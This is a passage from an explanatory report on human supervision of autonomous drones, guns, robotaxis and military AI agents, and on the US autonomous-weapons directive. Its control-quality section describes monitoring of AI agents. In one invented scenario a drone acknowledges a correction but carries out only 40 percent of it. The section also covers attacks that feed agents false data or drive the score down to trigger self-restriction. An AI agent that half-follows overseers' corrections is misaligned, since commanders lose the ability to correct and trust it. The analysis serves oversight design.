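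A system must be able to remain safely in its fallback state. Cars can usually pull over and ships can slow down, and both have their own fallback rules. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest that it circle in clear airspace. For a spacecraft, they suggest a safe orbit. The aircraft can circle only while its fuel lasts, so the plan also needs a place to land.

| System at the airfield | What happens if it simply stops | Better fallback |
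|---|---|---|
| Camera drone | It falls | Brake and hover, then land at a chosen spot before the battery runs out |
| Gun | Hostile drones get through | Stop firing, keep tracking, and call the crew to aim by hand |
| AI agent that drafts plans | The commander loses some time | Stop and ask the commander |

The gun is the hardest case because both errors can kill. If it stops without good reason, a drone may hit people on the airfield, and if it fails to stop when it should, a shell may hit someone in the field. Hobbs and colleagues observe that lifts can tolerate false alarms about someone standing in the doors, since passengers can almost always take the stairs. The commander can likewise provide alternatives to the gun: a crew ready to take over, jammers that keep working, and shelters. The better these alternatives are, the safer it is to stop the gun when in doubt.

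The commander should also decide beforehand which doubts should stop the gun. It should stop at once if there is a sign that someone has entered the fenced ground. It should not stop because of uncertainty about whether a drone is armed, since the commander settled that question in the order. In the eastern sector, where the commander has approved fire in advance, it should not stop for lack of live approval either. Oktenli argues that an action completed before anyone can intervene was, in practice, taken without authority. That is too strong for a shot the commander specifically authorised, and Oktenli's mechanism could accept the signed order as the authorisation it requires.

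An enemy can deliberately prevent the system from confirming a target, for instance by dazzling its camera. If every sensor fault stops the gun, this is an easy way to defeat it. A second camera in another position would make this harder, but the gun should still stop if both fail, because nothing else would confirm that it was firing at a drone.

Limits can also conflict. If an unannounced helicopter flies toward the camera drone near the western boundary, the drone may only be able to avoid a collision by flying over the houses. Some systems deal with the most urgent danger first, so they would avoid the helicopter and cross the boundary. That is probably the right choice here, but the commander has to decide before the flight, because a program that can only brake and hover would leave the drone in the helicopter's path.

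## Supervising the system and stepping in

A runtime monitor can keep the camera drone away from the houses, but it can't detect every unannounced helicopter or detect when an attack has changed into something the commander didn't plan for. In those cases, the operator must notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and send a command, and the command must take effect while it can still help. The intervention fails if any of these five steps fails. If each step worked 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the intervention would succeed only about 59 percent of the time.

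### From noticing to taking effect

Gaube and colleagues divide the arrangement into a task layer and an oversight layer. The task layer contains the work, the AI system, the people who use it and the rules they follow. The oversight layer contains the people who watch that work, their tools and their organisation. These are roles, and one person can hold both. An operator who uses the airfield's radar labels to choose a target works in the task layer. The same operator moves into the oversight layer when they override a wrong label and report that the software keeps making that mistake.

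Oversight also happens on different timescales. An operator watching in real time can stop a single action. Developers who study results over days or weeks can retrain or redesign the system, and compliance officers can enforce rules and contracts. Only the operator can act in time to save the helicopter, but the operator is unlikely to notice that the software mislabels one type of friendly drone in six of every hundred tracks. A developer with a month of records could find that error easily.

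At every speed, overseers monitor the system, assess the risk, decide, intervene and watch what happens next. Most of the conditions Gaube and colleagues list for this to work fit these five steps.

- **Notice.** The right information has to reach the operator in time and stand out from everything else on the screen.
- **Understand.** The operator has to interpret it correctly, which takes training and feedback on past cases.
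- **Decide.** The operator needs the authority, the skill and the willingness to act. If several people share the job, they also need to know who acts.
- **Send the command.** The intervention has to be available, and easy enough to use under pressure.
- **Take effect.** The command has to address the actual danger. Switching off a jammer does nothing about a gun that is tracking the wrong aircraft.

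They treat monitoring as signal detection, in which a person can miss a real problem or raise a false alarm. Telling operators to be more cautious makes them catch more problems, but also stop the gun more often when nothing is wrong. Clearer information can reduce both errors, so a commander should improve the display before telling operators to be more cautious.

How much the chain has to achieve depends on the operator's job. The easiest job is to take over when the system reports that it has reached its limits. Catching an error while the system reports no problem is harder. The hardest job is to correct wrong outputs and leave right ones unchanged, reliably enough that the person and the machine together do better than either would alone.

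### Veto, pause, takeover and abort

The four kinds of intervention need different screens and different links.

| Intervention | What it does | What the display must show | What the link must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Blocks one action before it starts, while the rest of the work goes on | The coming action, its target and the time left to object | Deliver one short message before the time runs out |
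| Pause | Holds all new actions so that the system can resume later | What has stopped, what is still running and how long it can safely wait | Deliver the order to stop quickly, and the order to resume later |
| Takeover | Gives the person direct control of some or all of the task | A live picture, the machine's condition and who has control now | Carry pictures and commands continuously, with little delay |
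| Abort | Ends the action or mission and sends the system to its fallback state | Whether there is still time, and where the system will end up | Deliver one command even if other channels fail, and return a confirmation |

When an operator can veto the system's actions, a broken link looks the same as an operator who has no objection, so safety depends on the commander's rule that the gun stops firing when the link fails. A takeover demands the most from the operator, who needs an accurate picture of the situation before taking control. At the airfield, the machine should keep tracking the target until the crew confirm they are aiming by hand.

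Driverless taxis use a weaker arrangement. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes remote staff who don't watch the cars continuously. An unsure car sends them a question and can use or reject the answer. A message typically takes about 150 milliseconds one way to staff in the United States and 250 milliseconds to staff abroad. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established what delay is safe for advice. Tesla's remote staff can take over and drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles per hour, which requires a better connection than giving advice does.

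Companies told the senator's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Federal investigators found that a Waymo passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. The car could reject advice but didn't recognise that this advice was wrong. A system that requests help because it can't assess a situation may also be unable to tell whether the help is correct.

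### Seventy-five seconds

Suppose the airfield's radar detects a hostile drone 3 kilometres away, approaching at 40 metres per second. It will arrive in 75 seconds. The machine takes 20 seconds to confirm the track, compare it with friendly flights and point a camera at the drone. After the operator decides, it takes another 15 seconds to pass on the order, aim, fire and bring the drone down. That leaves the operator 40 seconds to decide.

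If each decision takes 20 seconds, one operator has time to approve two engagements. When four drones arrive together, the operator doesn't get to two of them, and the gun doesn't fire at those two. The commander could let the gun fire unless the operator vetoes it, let the operator approve all four engagements as a group, or add a second operator. The results depend on the number of guns, because each engagement occupies a gun for 15 seconds.

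| Arrangement | Drones a person judges before a gun engages them | Drones stopped with one gun | Drones stopped with four guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, one operator | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Veto, with a 10-second countdown for all four | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Group approval, taking 30 seconds | 4, but only as a group | 1 | 4 |
| Approval, two operators | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The veto stops more drones because the gun starts before the operator can finish a 20-second judgment. With a 20-second countdown, one gun would stop only two drones, the same as under approval. A good display could direct the operator to the drone that the gun would engage second, and then to the third, so that the operator could finish judging both before the gun engaged them.

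With group approval, the operator decides whether four drones are a single hostile formation, rather than whether each one is hostile. This is reasonable if the drones appeared together and match in speed and height, but dangerous if a friendly drone is nearby, because one mistaken approval applies to all four. The system should exclude from the group any track that doesn't match.

At an airfield with one gun, a second operator makes no difference because the gun can't finish a third engagement in time. Even with more guns, the two operators need a fixed rule for dividing the targets, or both may study the same drone. A radar with a 4-kilometre range would help more, because it would add 25 seconds, enough for one operator to approve three engagements and one gun to complete them.

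Operator approval works only when the drone is slow enough. One decision plus the machine's steps takes 55 seconds, so a drone that covers 3 kilometres at about 55 metres per second or faster will arrive before the operator and the gun can finish. The commander has to decide beforehand what happens to drones that fast.

### How many systems one person can supervise

Researchers call the number of machines that one person can handle "fan-out". The basic formula uses two times:

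fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine performs acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring it back to acceptable performance. If a camera drone can fly for 180 seconds unattended and then needs 30 seconds of help, the fan-out, or the number of drones one operator can handle, is 180 ÷ 30 + 1 = 7. After helping one drone, the operator has just enough time to help the other six before the first needs attention again.

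That is an upper limit, because it assumes that the operator turns to each drone when needed and understands its situation immediately. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's* (Corbin, Kunzi and Yue, 2009) divides the waiting that occurs in practice into three parts: the time the operator takes to understand and solve the problem, the time a drone waits while the operator helps others, and the time the operator takes to respond to a new situation. If queuing and slow responses add 30 seconds to each visit, the example becomes 180 ÷ 60 + 1, and the limit falls from seven drones to four.

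In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) added waiting times to a simulation of uncrewed aircraft. The predicted number of aircraft one operator could supervise fell by up to 67 percent, mostly because operators lost situation awareness, their grasp of what is going on. It still fell by 36 percent in a highly automated system that needed the operator only for exceptions. This suggests that giving the operator a veto may not solve the problem, because the operator still has to know when to use it.

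Fan-out also treats the machines as independent. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, an article on the Australian Army's plans for mixed teams of people and robots, warns that interdependencies become harder to manage as a team grows and that one malfunction can cascade through the others. The number of possible pairings rises from six with four drones to 190 with twenty. The formula also uses average times, which are a poor guide to an emergency in which every machine needs help at once.

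### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened its traffic lights. Waymo's taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the cars coped fairly well at first and sent more requests as the blackout continued into the evening.

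*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and stopped for more than two minutes on 1,593 occasions. The car eventually drove on in 96 percent of cases. Waymo told KQED that its roadside crews and tow trucks retrieved cars 62 times (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026). Waymo (2026) also told the state regulator that it can't always tell whether a stopped car needed the remote help it received, so nobody knows how many of the stops a less cautious rule would have prevented.

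In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Such a ratio can work on ordinary days and fail in a blackout. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that each car sends one request an hour and each answer takes a minute. The fleet then creates 50 hours of work every hour, which 70 people can manage. If 829 of the cars start sending a request every ten minutes, the work rises to about 119 hours every hour, and the queue grows until the requests slow down. The real rates are unknown, because all seven companies that Senator Markey's office questioned refused to disclose how often remote staff step in.

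People trying to intervene from outside also had to wait. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. A stalled Waymo stopped an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but clearing the streets took hours longer, and the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m.

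There had been a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the same hotline during an emergency without getting an effective response.

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. It is sensible for a car to stop and request help when it can't determine what to do, but Waymo had let hundreds of cars depend on the same staff. The two kinds of failure overlap, though, since part of Waymo's remedy was a software update that gives the cars information about power cuts so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society also points out that some of the taxis were blocking one another, so helping each car separately might not have cleared the jam.

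Waymo also said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but at a hearing in March 2026 it couldn't say how many people it had added. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor asked for statewide standards after gridlock involving Waymo cars on 4 July. *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) reports that in November, after its cars had caused backups during a flood, the company paused all service in the city before the next storms arrived. Pausing early loses the company some business, but it doesn't rely on a supervisor who is already overloaded.

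The airfield's staff could be overloaded in the same way if an enemy jammed every camera drone at once and they all sent requests for help. The commander should staff for that moment rather than for an average night. The system could also combine identical requests, so that one answer, such as "hover until the jamming stops", serves every drone. A drone that gets no answer needs a fallback that doesn't put it in another drone's way.

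### Attention and automation bias

Even an operator who has enough time to step in may not do it well. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why good automation can make supervision harder. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts they couldn't automate, including taking over when something goes wrong. Operators get less practice as the machine improves, while the emergencies that remain need more skill than ordinary work. Bainbridge also cited research showing that people can't effectively monitor a source of information for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it.

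Later experiments support much of this. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 of them and found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people understood the situation less well and coped worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely once the machine moved from analysing information to choosing actions, as the airfield system would if it went from labelling a drone to proposing to shoot it down.

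Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that results from simple laboratory tasks would apply to complex work. They tested trained operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator and did not find the trade-off. Onnasch and her co-authors replied that the experiments were not a proper test of it. The disagreement remains open, but both sets of results can be right. Nuclear operators have years of training, detailed procedures and colleagues who check their work, which may protect them from problems that affect a student using an unfamiliar program. A newly trained airfield crew probably falls in between, so the commander shouldn't assume it is as well protected as a nuclear crew.

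Automation bias can affect experts too. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from about 80 percent to about 20 percent.

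A little knowledge of AI may make people more likely to rely on it too much. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust its advice, those with slightly more were prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, so the study is weak evidence about trained soldiers, but it is a reason to be wary of short introductory courses.

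Gaube and colleagues warn that organisations can make the problem worse with productivity targets that reward people for accepting outputs quickly. They also say that an AI's explanations do not guarantee that its overseers understand it. A commander can shorten watches to about half an hour, give operators regular practice at aiming by hand, and refuse to judge a crew by how fast it approves shots.

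### The Patriot in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003, one battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. According to the British inquiry, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They received no friendly identification signal from the Tornado, whose equipment had probably failed. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived, so they lacked a wider picture of the air traffic. Their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms.

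The battery that shot down the Tornado had a human in the loop, since soldiers made the decision to fire. The chain failed at the "understand" step because the soldiers could see the track but had little besides the machine's label to identify it.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to *Army of None* (2018), by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, the system was tracking what appeared to be a ballistic missile, and a commander ordered the launchers to be made ready. The commander meant this as preparation, but the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. A screen that clearly displayed "making ready will fire" might have prevented the launch.

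Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery after the aircraft's instruments indicated a hostile radar. Nobody was hurt, but the episode shows how a mistake by one system can cause a false alarm for the operator of another.

A US Defense Science Board review later found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, but in this war Iraq launched few missiles while coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties. When friendly aircraft outnumber missiles by that much, most alarms can be false even if the software is accurate. Suppose 1,000 friendly aircraft fly past for every enemy missile, and the software detects every missile but mistakes one friendly aircraft in 500 for a missile. Two of every three alarms will then be for friendly aircraft.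 An operator who knows only that the software correctly identifies 99.8 percent of friendly aircraft will trust its alarms far too much.

The airfield commander should tell the crew how often alarms have turned out to be real under current conditions, as well as how accurate the software was in tests. If friendly traffic increases, the crew should trust the same alarm less.

### A score for the quality of control

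All of these failures can develop while the operator still appears to be in charge. Sahoo proposes measuring control of military AI agents continuously during a mission, using a Control Quality Score that combines six measures, each from 0 to 1.

| Measure | What it compares or counts | Alert below |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | What operators meant by their instructions and how the agent understood them | 0.7 |
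| Correction | The change in behaviour that the operator ordered and the change that followed | 0.6 |
| Belief | The agent's confidence in key assessments and the operator's | 0.6 |
| Irreversibility | How much remains of a budget for actions that nobody can undo | 0.3 |
| Freshness | The time since the operator last confirmed a summary of the agent's state | 0.5 |
| Swarm | The share of agents that respond and follow their orders | 0.7 |

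The score is the lowest of the six, so a good result on one can't hide a bad result on another:

CQS = min(n₁, n₂, n₃, n₄, n₅, n₆)

Above 0.8, the mission continues normally. Between 0.6 and 0.8, the commander checks the agents more often. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions. Between 0.2 and 0.4, they may only protect themselves and hold position unless a person authorises something more. Below 0.2, they enter a fallback state. A mechanism outside the agents enforces these restrictions.

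To keep the measures current, the commander also sends "control probes", which are small, harmless corrections that look like routine orders. For example, the commander might order a drone to turn a secondary sensor slightly. If the drone does not carry out the order, the commander learns of the problem before giving an order that matters.

Sahoo illustrates the score with an invented mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing. After 23 minutes, an enemy feeds them false sensor data, three of them believe in a target that isn't there, and the score falls from 0.92 to 0.64. The commander tells the three drones to disregard the target. One acknowledges the order but makes only 40 percent of the ordered change, and the score falls to 0.58, which restricts all eight. The commander resets that drone's beliefs, and by minute 45 the score is back to 0.86.

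The example calculates the correction measure inconsistently. Sahoo divides 0.4 by a target of 0.6 to get 0.67 for the disobedient drone, but uses a target of 1 at the start of the mission and after the reset. With a target of 1 throughout, the score would have fallen to 0.40, the lowest value at which the agents could still take reversible actions freely.

The irreversibility budget has a larger flaw. The rules freeze it once the remaining share drops below 0.6, so an agent that has used more than 40 percent cannot use the rest of what the commander allowed, even if everything is going well. The freeze also comes long before the dashboard's alert at 0.3. Separating planned use of the budget from signs of lost control would fix this.

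Automation bias could also raise the score. The belief measure is highest when the agent and the operator agree, so an operator who accepts whatever the agent reports will appear to have excellent control. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado might have scored well because they believed the system's output. A better version would compare the agent's assessment with one the operator recorded before seeing it.

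Nobody has validated the score. Sahoo reports no trial, says the six measures still need calibration against real data, and acknowledges that the extra monitoring could overload operators. An enemy could also push the score down to make the agents restrict themselves, which Sahoo calls "denial-of-governance". Hiding the thresholds and varying them slightly might make this harder, but the variation would also make the agents less predictable to their own crew.

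Some of the six measurements could be useful without being combined into one number. Before relying on an AI agent to help plan the airfield's defence, the commander could give it a small correction and check that the plan changes as ordered. If it doesn't, the commander has found a fault that an average or minimum of the six uncertain measurements might have obscured.

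## United States rules for autonomous weapons

The airfield commander sets the gun's limits, but other people decide whether it may enter service. In the United States, they follow the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It is an internal order to the armed forces and the Pentagon's civilian staff, and the department can replace it without a vote in Congress. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The latest public version dates from January 2023, and President Trump has since ordered another rewrite.

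### Which weapons the directive covers

The directive sorts weapons mainly by who selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself. An "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon is also designed to let an operator stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon is designed to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

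A semi-autonomous weapon may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, choose when to fire and steer itself to the target, as long as the operator decides what it attacks. The operator can choose a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but "any tank of this model" is too general.

Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch. They can count as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that the missile's sensor will find only the target the operator chose. The category depends on how the crew uses the missile as well as how the missile works. If a crew fired the same missile into a valley where they only expected to find tanks, the missile would be hard to classify as semi-autonomous.

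Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, which means making the weapon available for real operations. Four groups of weapons don't need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed base, or a vehicle or ship with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks
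- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

The two exemptions for supervised weapons also apply only to attacks on objects ("materiel" in the directive). The directive does not cover mines, unguided munitions, unarmed vehicles, cyber tools or anything that isn't a weapon.

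| Part of the airfield's defence | How the directive would treat it |
|---|---|
| Gun | Autonomous, because one of its modes fires without approval. It is exempt from senior review while it defends the base against drones and the operator can stop it in time. |
| Jammers | Exempt if they only jam drones |
| Camera drone | Not covered, because it is unarmed |
| AI agent that drafts plans | Probably not covered, because it isn't a weapon |

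Commanders may not use or modify an exempt weapon outside the terms of its exemption, so the gun would need senior approval before the commander could let it fire by itself at people climbing the fence. The directive gives no minimum time for an operator to react, so it is unclear whether a half-second veto like the one Singer describes for the C-RAM would count as supervision.

### One weapon, two reviews

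Suppose the enemy launches its drones from trucks about 30 kilometres from the airfield, and the Army proposes a small armed drone to destroy the trucks. The armed drone would fly to a square five kilometres on each side, search it for up to 40 minutes and dive onto a launch truck. It would be out of radio contact for most of the flight.

The Army first has to classify the drone. It is autonomous because the operator would choose the square and the type of target but not the particular truck. The exemption for defending a base covers only supervised weapons that intercept attacks. Nobody could supervise this drone once it lost contact, so it would not qualify, though its makers might argue that it protects the airfield. The directive calls for a written record of any decision that a weapon is exempt. A working group of officials can advise on doubtful cases, but only if someone in the service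 or agency concerned asks, so a classification that is too lenient might go unchallenged.

The first review comes before formal development. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would all have to approve the drone after verifying seven things.

| What the officials verify | What the Army might show them |
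|---|---|
| The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment. | The commander chooses the square after studying who uses its roads, and the drone won't launch without a time limit. |
| Engagements stay within the intended area and time. | A navigation system and a timer enforce both limits. |
| The design and planned use account for risks to non-targets. | The drone attacks only a truck with a launch rail, and never in a town. |
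| The design makes failures less likely and less harmful. | The drone has a second navigation sensor, protection against tampering, and a warhead that disarms outside the square. |
| There are plans for realistic tests. | Trials will include jamming, decoys and farm trucks. |
| There are plans to follow the department's AI principles. | Engineers will document the software and the images they use to train it. |
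| Lawyers have completed a preliminary review. | The lawyers have examined whether the drone can distinguish military trucks from civilian ones. |

A weapon that can't stay within its limits on area and time must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. The truck-hunting drone usually has no operator to contact, so it would have to end the attack.

The second review comes before fielding, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. By then the officials should have evidence instead of plans. Demonstrations must show that the controls, training and doctrine let people exercise appropriate judgment. Tests must cover realistic conditions, including enemy interference, and show that engineers can reprogram the drone quickly. If the drone dived onto a farm truck carrying a long ladder, for example, the engineers would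 need to correct the software before the drone repeated the mistake in combat. The officials also check that trained operators can understand the controls, that lawyers have finished their review, and that somebody will monitor changes in the drone's surroundings, data and use.

The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. Minimising explicitly does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never attacking anything. This is a reasonable standard for a weapon, but the directive sets no figure, so the officials decide what is acceptable.

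If the Army later wanted the drone to hunt fuel tankers, or to search a city, it would probably need both approvals again. A new review is necessary when the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval doesn't cover them. This rule is harder to apply to a recognition program that engineers retrain every month than to a new kind of target, because each change may be small while the total over a year is large. The directive does require tests to check that software changes haven't weakened critical safety features.

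In an urgent case, the Army could avoid the senior reviews of the drone by getting a waiver from the deputy secretary of defense. Any of the officials involved may request one, and the clause sets no expiry date. A waiver would remove only the senior approvals and the checks attached to them. The separate requirements for testing, legal review and operator training would still apply.

### No human in the loop required

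The truck-hunting drone could pass both reviews even though it would attack without human approval and nobody could stop the attacks. US policy does not require a human in the loop, although officials have sometimes said it does. That phrase appears nowhere in the directive's policy, review rules or definitions.

The rules require a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In the first review, officials look for this judgment in the planning and use of the weapon. A commander who chooses the target type, the square and the time limit can therefore satisfy the requirement before launch, much as Wood proposes. Other parts of the text support this reading. The reviews exist so that officials can approve some autonomous weapons, and operator supervision is compulsory only for some of the exemptions.

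The misunderstanding is common inside the Pentagon too. A former official whose office rewrote the directive says in War on the Rocks that many people in the department thought the 2012 version prohibited autonomous weapons, while campaigners outside suspected the Pentagon of stockpiling them. The former official thinks these myths hold back weapons that the policy allows. The myths can also lead the public to believe in a safeguard that doesn't exist. A legislator who believes that a person approves every strike has little reason to ask how the commander chose the square.

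### Human Rights Watch and the defenders

Human Rights Watch (2023) acknowledges that the directive shows the Pentagon is serious about having policies and processes for these weapons. But it calls the directive an inadequate response to their ethical, legal, accountability and security risks, and finds that it has not changed radically since 2012. The International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School, which co-produced the report, warns that the directive could make autonomous weapons easier to develop. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, quoted in Breaking Defense, describes it as "not a policy of self-restraint".

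The directive's defenders accept much of that description. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that the directive prohibits no particular weapon. They see the 2023 version as useful because it sets out what developers have to do. That version runs to 24 pages, up from 15, and adds a flowchart, ethical principles and the working group that advises on reviews.

The two sides therefore agree on most of what the directive does. They disagree about whether a government should ban some weapons in advance or judge each one individually. Wareham is right that the text contains no firm prohibition, even on weapons that select people as targets. Deveraux's proposal for a list of banned targets would add one. But the military wouldn't necessarily develop these weapons more carefully without the directive, because a clear route to approval can speed up a weapon and still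 force its makers to do tests and legal work they might otherwise have skipped.

Outsiders can judge the review procedure only by its written rules unless they know how often it has changed or stopped a weapon. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the process. Some details may need to stay secret, but the department could publish the number of approvals, refusals and waivers without describing any weapon.

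The timing of the first review is another weakness. Horowitz also said that the directive doesn't cover science and technology work, so researchers can build and test experimental weapons before any senior official examines them. By the time of the review, the military may have spent years and a lot of money on the idea, which makes it harder to refuse. The second review is harder to avoid because the directive counts putting a prototype into operational use as fielding, so the Army couldn't skip the review by sending the truck-hunting drone to war as an "experiment".

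### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy for adopting AI faster, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon would require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. The order implied that the department would also reconsider its own earlier restraints.

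"Any lawful use" can include autonomous weapons, since no US law described here forbids them and the directive provides a way to approve them. The directive is a department policy rather than a statute, so a use that broke it would not necessarily be illegal. If a vendor agreed to any lawful use and the contract set no other limits, the Pentagon could relax its own policy without asking the vendor again.

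Anthropic, a Pentagon contractor, refused to let the department use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of US citizens, and rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against those uses. On 27 February the Pentagon rejected these limits. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) took this decision as a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. The Arms Control Association calls the department's actions against Anthropic in February and March coercive and unprecedented.

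The dispute alone can't fully support that conclusion, because a government may refuse to let a supplier set its weapons policy and still have strict rules of its own. An elected government also has a better claim than a company to decide which weapons its forces use. But a developer may know more than its customer about where a model is unreliable, and a limit based on that knowledge is closer to a safety rating than to a political veto. Contracts are a weak way to impose either kind of limit, since the customer can look for a supplier that doesn't insist on it. When vendors set fewer limits, more depends on the directive, which the president ordered the Pentagon to rewrite a few months later.

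### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, the memorandum orders the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and reverses several Biden administration oversight requirements. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update its autonomous weapons directive and requires a review every year after that.

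*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. Annual reviews should help the rules keep up with AI, but they could also complicate approval because a weapon may take several years to develop. The Army might design the truck-hunting drone under one version of the rules and request permission to field it under another. A new version should therefore specify which rules apply to weapons already in development.

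Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Hegseth on 12 June with more than half a dozen questions and requested answers by 26 June. He first asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and AI targeting recommendations from causing friendly fire against US troops. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new Pentagon organisation, had staff dedicated to preventing and analysing civilian harm.

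Gallego (2026) doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis. He pointed to the memorandum's aim of "eliminat[ing] unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and its call to adapt commercial and open-source AI. He also argued that if a US weapon killed allied troops or local civilians, the host country might restrict American use of its bases or airspace. An enemy would then have a reason to cause such an incident, for instance by feeding false data to a weapon the Pentagon had fielded hastily. A Patriot air defence system killed allies without any such deception in 2003, when it destroyed a British Tornado.

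During a war, a slow review can leave troops without a defence they need, and some requirements may add delay without making a weapon safer. The Pentagon could shorten the process without removing a safeguard by running tests and legal reviews at the same time, or by setting deadlines for officials' decisions. Dropping the second review would remove a safeguard, because it is the only point at which officials see how the finished weapon performs with trained operators.

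IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had not released the new directive by late September, more than three weeks after the deadline. No issued version had appeared publicly by early December, though the department may have completed one without publishing it. It is therefore unclear what the rewrite changes or whether it keeps the two senior reviews.

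### Weapons or the software behind them

Whoever writes a new directive also has to decide how much of the software behind a strike it should cover. According to a Washington Post report that IANS cites, an Anthropic chatbot helped American forces pick out almost 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. That averages one target about every 86 seconds, although many analysts may have been working at the same time. Such software may never count as an autonomous weapon if it only recommends targets and people approve them. The directive doesn't apply to software that isn't part of a weapon system.

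CSIS would treat the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Just Security would instead have the Pentagon tighten its existing definitions without overhauling them. A broad definition would cover the airfield's planning agent, which makes sense if the agent decides which targets the commander sees. It could also cover maps, weather forecasts and supply programs, and overwhelm the three officials with reviews. A workable middle course would be to review any software that selects, ranks or filters targets, whether or not it is attached to a weapon. That would address Davidovic's objection that an agent's choices can determine a strike before a person approves it.

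The Pentagon is reorganising to use many more autonomous weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets the dates. Guidance to the armed forces was due by 4 December, the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should begin limited operations by 1 October 2027.

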